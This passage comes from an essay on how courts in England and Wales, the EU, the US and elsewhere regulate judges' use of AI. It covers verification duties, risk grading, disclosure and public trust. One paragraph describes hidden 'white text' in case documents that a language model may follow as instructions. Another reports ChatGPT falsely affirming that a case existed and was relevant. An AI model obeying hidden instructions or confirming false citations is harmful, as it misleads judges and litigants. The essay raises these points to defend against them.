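A ban on AI also works only if people obey it when nobody is checking. One of the two American judges who withdrew rulings in 2025 had already banned AI in his chambers.

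### A duty to check everything

The judiciary of England and Wales relies more on checking. It published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary) on 9 October 2026. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable for it, according to Rose (2026) in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*. Legal Cheek reports that the judiciary also bans AI from deciding the outcome of a case or replacing the judge's own reasoning and discretion.

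Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access disabled. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that a steering group has to assess each new product or use before it goes ahead. The judiciary has also piloted tools on tasks such as summaries and chronologies, partly to find out how much human checking the tools need. Error rates from these pilots could help a judge decide where to spend 20 minutes of checking, which a duty to verify everything does not do.

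The statement complements older and more specific advice in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), under which judges "must always read the underlying documents". In the delivery dispute, reading all 3,000 pages at one minute a page would take 50 hours. The judge would then have a good chance of finding the email that the AI summary omitted. The summary would save little time, though it may still be useful as an index. If the judge read only the summary, probably no one would notice that the rule had been broken to save those 50 hours.

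The guidance also warns about "white text", which is text that someone has hidden in a document, for instance by using white letters on a white background. A judge reading the page does not see it, but a language model processes it and may follow it as instructions. Software that removes hidden text would be a better safeguard than careful reading.

Verification also has to use an independent source. In a South African case, Judge E. Bezuidenhout tested ChatGPT with a citation that the court had been unable to verify. It falsely replied that the case existed and was relevant, according to ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*. If the rules don't require an independent source, a judge could ask a chatbot to confirm its own citations and sincerely claim to have verified them.

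The three court systems treat the same tasks quite differently.

| Task | Gujarat | Quebec | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find case law | Allowed if the judge checks each citation | Allowed only within specified sources | Not recommended for finding law the judge cannot verify |
| Summarise documents | Banned for testimony; for other documents, the user must read the original | No analysis of facts or evidence | Allowed, but the judge must read the documents |
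| Write the reasons | Banned, even with review | Banned | AI must not displace the judge's reasoning |
| Improve the judge's own text | Allowed | Allowed, but judges should not enter draft judgments | Possible with an approved tool |

### Duties for suppliers

The European Union's AI Act also places duties on the companies that build the tools. It classes a tool as high-risk if it is meant to help a court research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. Similar tools for settling disputes outside court are also high-risk, but purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are not. Suppliers must test high-risk tools and assess their risks before selling them (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026, *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*). An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for court tools from August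 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design a high-risk tool so that people can oversee it effectively. The person overseeing the tool must be able to understand its limits and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. That person must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which Article 14 calls automation bias. Courts that use the tool must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

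The design duty is promising because it could make checking easier, for example through links to the right passages. Awareness alone may achieve less, since the warning about overconfidence that Li and colleagues tested did not measurably improve people's accuracy. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that a judge has to catch, so a supplier might argue that a warning and a reject button are enough, without testing whether judges use them well.

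The Act classifies a tool as high-risk based on its intended purpose, so it is less clear how the Act applies when a judge uses a general chatbot on their own initiative. Kieslich and colleagues also point out that the EU leaves risk assessment mainly to the companies themselves, which have an interest in the result.

### Grading by risk

The National Center for State Courts, an American organisation that advises courts, sorts uses of AI into four levels by their potential to violate constitutional rights. Drafting emails is a minimal risk and needs only general supervision. Legal research and drafting opinions are moderate risks, so someone must actively verify the output. Pretrial risk scores and sentencing recommendations are high risks, so a person must review them and make the final decision. The organisation considers automated decisions about imprisonment, family relations or health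 unacceptable. The R Street Institute reproduces the scheme.

Grading lets judges spend their limited checking time where mistakes would do the most harm. But ranking drafts below risk scores is questionable, because a draft opinion can also concern someone's liberty, and a judge can ignore a score more easily than a draft.

A better grading would include the chance that a judge will miss an error. Suppose a score is wrong in 30 cases out of 100 but changes the judge's decision in only three of them. A draft that is wrong in six cases out of 100 also leads to three bad decisions if the judge misses half of its errors.

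### Does a duty to review work?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people cannot reliably carry out the oversight these policies require, including finding errors. Worse, the promise of human oversight can make officials comfortable with a tool they would reject if it acted alone. If the tool then fails, the person supervising it takes the blame.

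This argument is strongest where a tool does something people do badly. A judge might want help with 3,000 pages because nobody reads that many with full attention, and for the same reason the judge will find it hard to check what the tool left out. The argument is weaker for a loan claim where the judge can open two documents and count the years.

The R Street Institute, by contrast, favours light regulation. It argues that lawyers already have a professional duty to provide accurate citations, so separate rules on reviewing AI output are redundant. Lawyers made unsupported claims long before computers existed. The Institute believes lawyers and judges should experiment with AI as long as they remain accountable for their work.

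Colin Birss also stressed that he took full personal responsibility for the ChatGPT summary in his judgment. But he could check the summary because he already knew the law, and Green doubts that people will generally be able to make such checks.

Accountability can still make judges more careful, but the effect depends on whether anyone discovers the errors. Suppose a judge thinks a citation has a 2% chance of being wrong, and one wrong citation in ten is eventually discovered. Skipping a 20-minute check then carries a 0.2% chance of being caught in an error. A judge who cared only about the penalty would skip the check unless the penalty seemed worse than about 167 hours of work (20 minutes divided by 0.2%). If a link to the source cut the check to three minutes, that figure would fall to 25 hours. Conscientious judges have better reasons to check, but their time is also limited.

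R Street acknowledges that judges face few formal consequences for AI errors, while lawyers face sanctions and public embarrassment, so its case for relying on accountability is weaker for judges. Green's proposal that agencies should have to produce evidence that people can oversee a tool before adopting it is more convincing. A court could gather this evidence by testing reviewers on closed cases with planted errors. The duty to review would remain useful because it identifies who must correct a mistake, but the court would also know from the test how many mistakes the review was likely to miss.

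### When the tool leads

The American Arbitration Association, a private dispute resolution provider, has reversed the usual roles in its AI arbitration service. Suttle quotes the association's chief technology officer, who describes the concept as letting "the AI lead". A person then reviews and validates the output.

ITWeb reports that the South African judge Ingrid Opperman has distinguished AI as an assistant from AI as "a decision-maker or verifier of last instance". Under the association's design, the tool first decides the case, and a person does the final check of the award. Whether the person also decides depends on how much independent work they do. If they read the parties' documents and form a view before opening the draft, they may well reject it. If they read only the draft, they can notice a contradiction or a strange sentence, but they can't tell that the tool ignored an important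 document.

The number of corrections a reviewer makes is a poor measure of whether the review is more than a formality. Suppose the tool is wrong in 2% of its awards and the reviewer catches half of those errors. The reviewer would correct one award in 100 on average, but would correct none in about 37% of batches of 100 (0.99¹⁰⁰). In those batches, the reviewer's record would look the same as that of someone who signed every award without reading it. Planting errors in ten drafts would distinguish the two much better, because a reviewer with a 50% chance of catching each error would almost never miss all ten.

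Courts can also act after an award is issued. According to Suttle, Quebec's courts annulled an arbitration award in 2026 that appeared to be substantially AI-drafted, even though it was issued in an arbitrator's name. Annulment protects the losing party from a defective decision, but only after both sides have paid for the arbitration and one has paid to challenge the award.

### Responsibility after the decision

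The best-known American ruling on risk scores at sentencing is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The trial judge mentioned his high COMPAS risk scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the maker kept its method secret, that scores based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool improperly took his sex into account.

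The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but set limits for later cases. Judges may consider the score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must warn the judge about its limits, including that it identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.

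The duty to give independent reasons makes a judge look beyond the score, but those reasons cannot show whether the score influenced the result. A typical file may support a sentence of either four or six years, so a judge whom the score moved from four to six can find independent reasons for six. The standard warning is the same in every case, so it cannot help the judge identify the scores most likely to be wrong.

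A higher court can correct such a decision on appeal if the error is visible in the judge's reasons and the losing party can afford to challenge it. Disciplinary bodies can punish the judge's conduct even if the result was right. India's Supreme Court also looked at conduct rather than the result in the Vijayawada case.

Litigants in the United States usually cannot sue a judge over a ruling. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a man claimed that a Nevada state judge had left his case entirely to AI. He argued that the ruling was therefore not the act of a judge, so she should lose her immunity from civil suits. Federal judge Gloria Navarro rejected this argument in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*. Producing a decision in a pending case is a normal judicial task, so immunity applied however the state judge had allegedly performed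 it. Immunity does not cover non-judicial acts or judges who completely lack jurisdiction, but Navarro found that neither exception applied.

Navarro did not decide whether the state judge had used AI or whether the law would allow it. Judicial immunity exists so that judges can decide cases without fearing lawsuits from everyone who loses. An exception for alleged AI use would be easy to abuse, since a losing party can rarely know how a judge reached a decision. Litigants can still appeal or file a disciplinary complaint, but someone harmed by an unchecked ruling will usually get no compensation from the judge.

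### Disclosure

None of these remedies works well if nobody knows that a judge used AI. In August 2026 Sarah Smith, a state trial judge in Illinois, published a standing order describing how she uses it. She uses AI to edit her writing and summarise materials, but states that she never delegates decisions to it. According to the National Law Review, her main tool is Westlaw's CoCounsel, which she also uses to research the law and look for weaknesses in holdings. Smith already required lawyers to tell their opponents about some uses of AI and thought it unfair not to hold herself to the same standard.

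In England, judges are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. In October 2026, an English body that advises on civil justice proposed that experts should declare any AI use that influenced the substance of their reports, and that witnesses should certify that AI did not influence the substance of their evidence. Its review did not cover judges' own use of AI (Gowling WLG, *AI In Court*, 2026).

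A general statement like Smith's may make a judge think about limits in advance, and it gives lawyers a standard to quote later. But it doesn't show which tool a judge used in a particular case. In the delivery dispute, the supplier would learn that the judge sometimes reads AI summaries, but not that the summary of the supplier's file had left out the June email.

Courts could make disclosure more useful by sending an AI chronology or summary to both parties before the judge decides. If it left out something that helped one party, that party's lawyer would have a strong reason to find the omission while the judge could still correct it. This would work better for documents that describe the case file than for drafts of the judge's reasoning, which courts have good grounds to keep confidential. It would also be less useful to parties without lawyers.

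### What the public accepts

Smith expects transparency to increase confidence in the judiciary, but the evidence from other settings is less encouraging. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann report 13 experiments on how disclosing AI use affects trust in people and organisations, including professors, analysts and investment funds. Participants consistently trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who disclosed nothing, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. But trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use.

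If people react to judges in the same way, a judge who discloses AI use would lose some trust at first, but less than one who is found out. Saying nothing would preserve more trust only while the AI use stays hidden, and opponents have strong reasons to look for AI errors in a ruling. The experiments did not test judges, who may lose more trust because people expect them to decide personally, or less because they publish reasons that others can check.

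National surveys in Germany and the Netherlands found low approval for AI in the legal system, according to Kieslich and colleagues. In a German survey of 71 uses of AI, people rated deciding legal cases as high in risk and limited in benefit. Legal Cheek reports that Geoffrey Vos, the outgoing head of civil justice in England and Wales, thinks the public will probably come to accept decisions made by AI.

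These results provide little evidence about how people view a judge who uses AI but still makes the decision. In their own survey, Kieslich and colleagues asked a representative sample of 488 Germans about a chatbot that gives legal advice and a tool that proposes settlements in place of a human judge. People might object to both and still accept an AI-generated chronology of a case. Researchers could test this by showing people the same ruling with different statements about how the judge had used AI, from proofreading to writing a first draft, and asking how fair they thought the ruling was. They should also tell some participants that the judge hadn't disclosed the AI use and the losing party had discovered it, since courts that don't disclose AI use run that risk.
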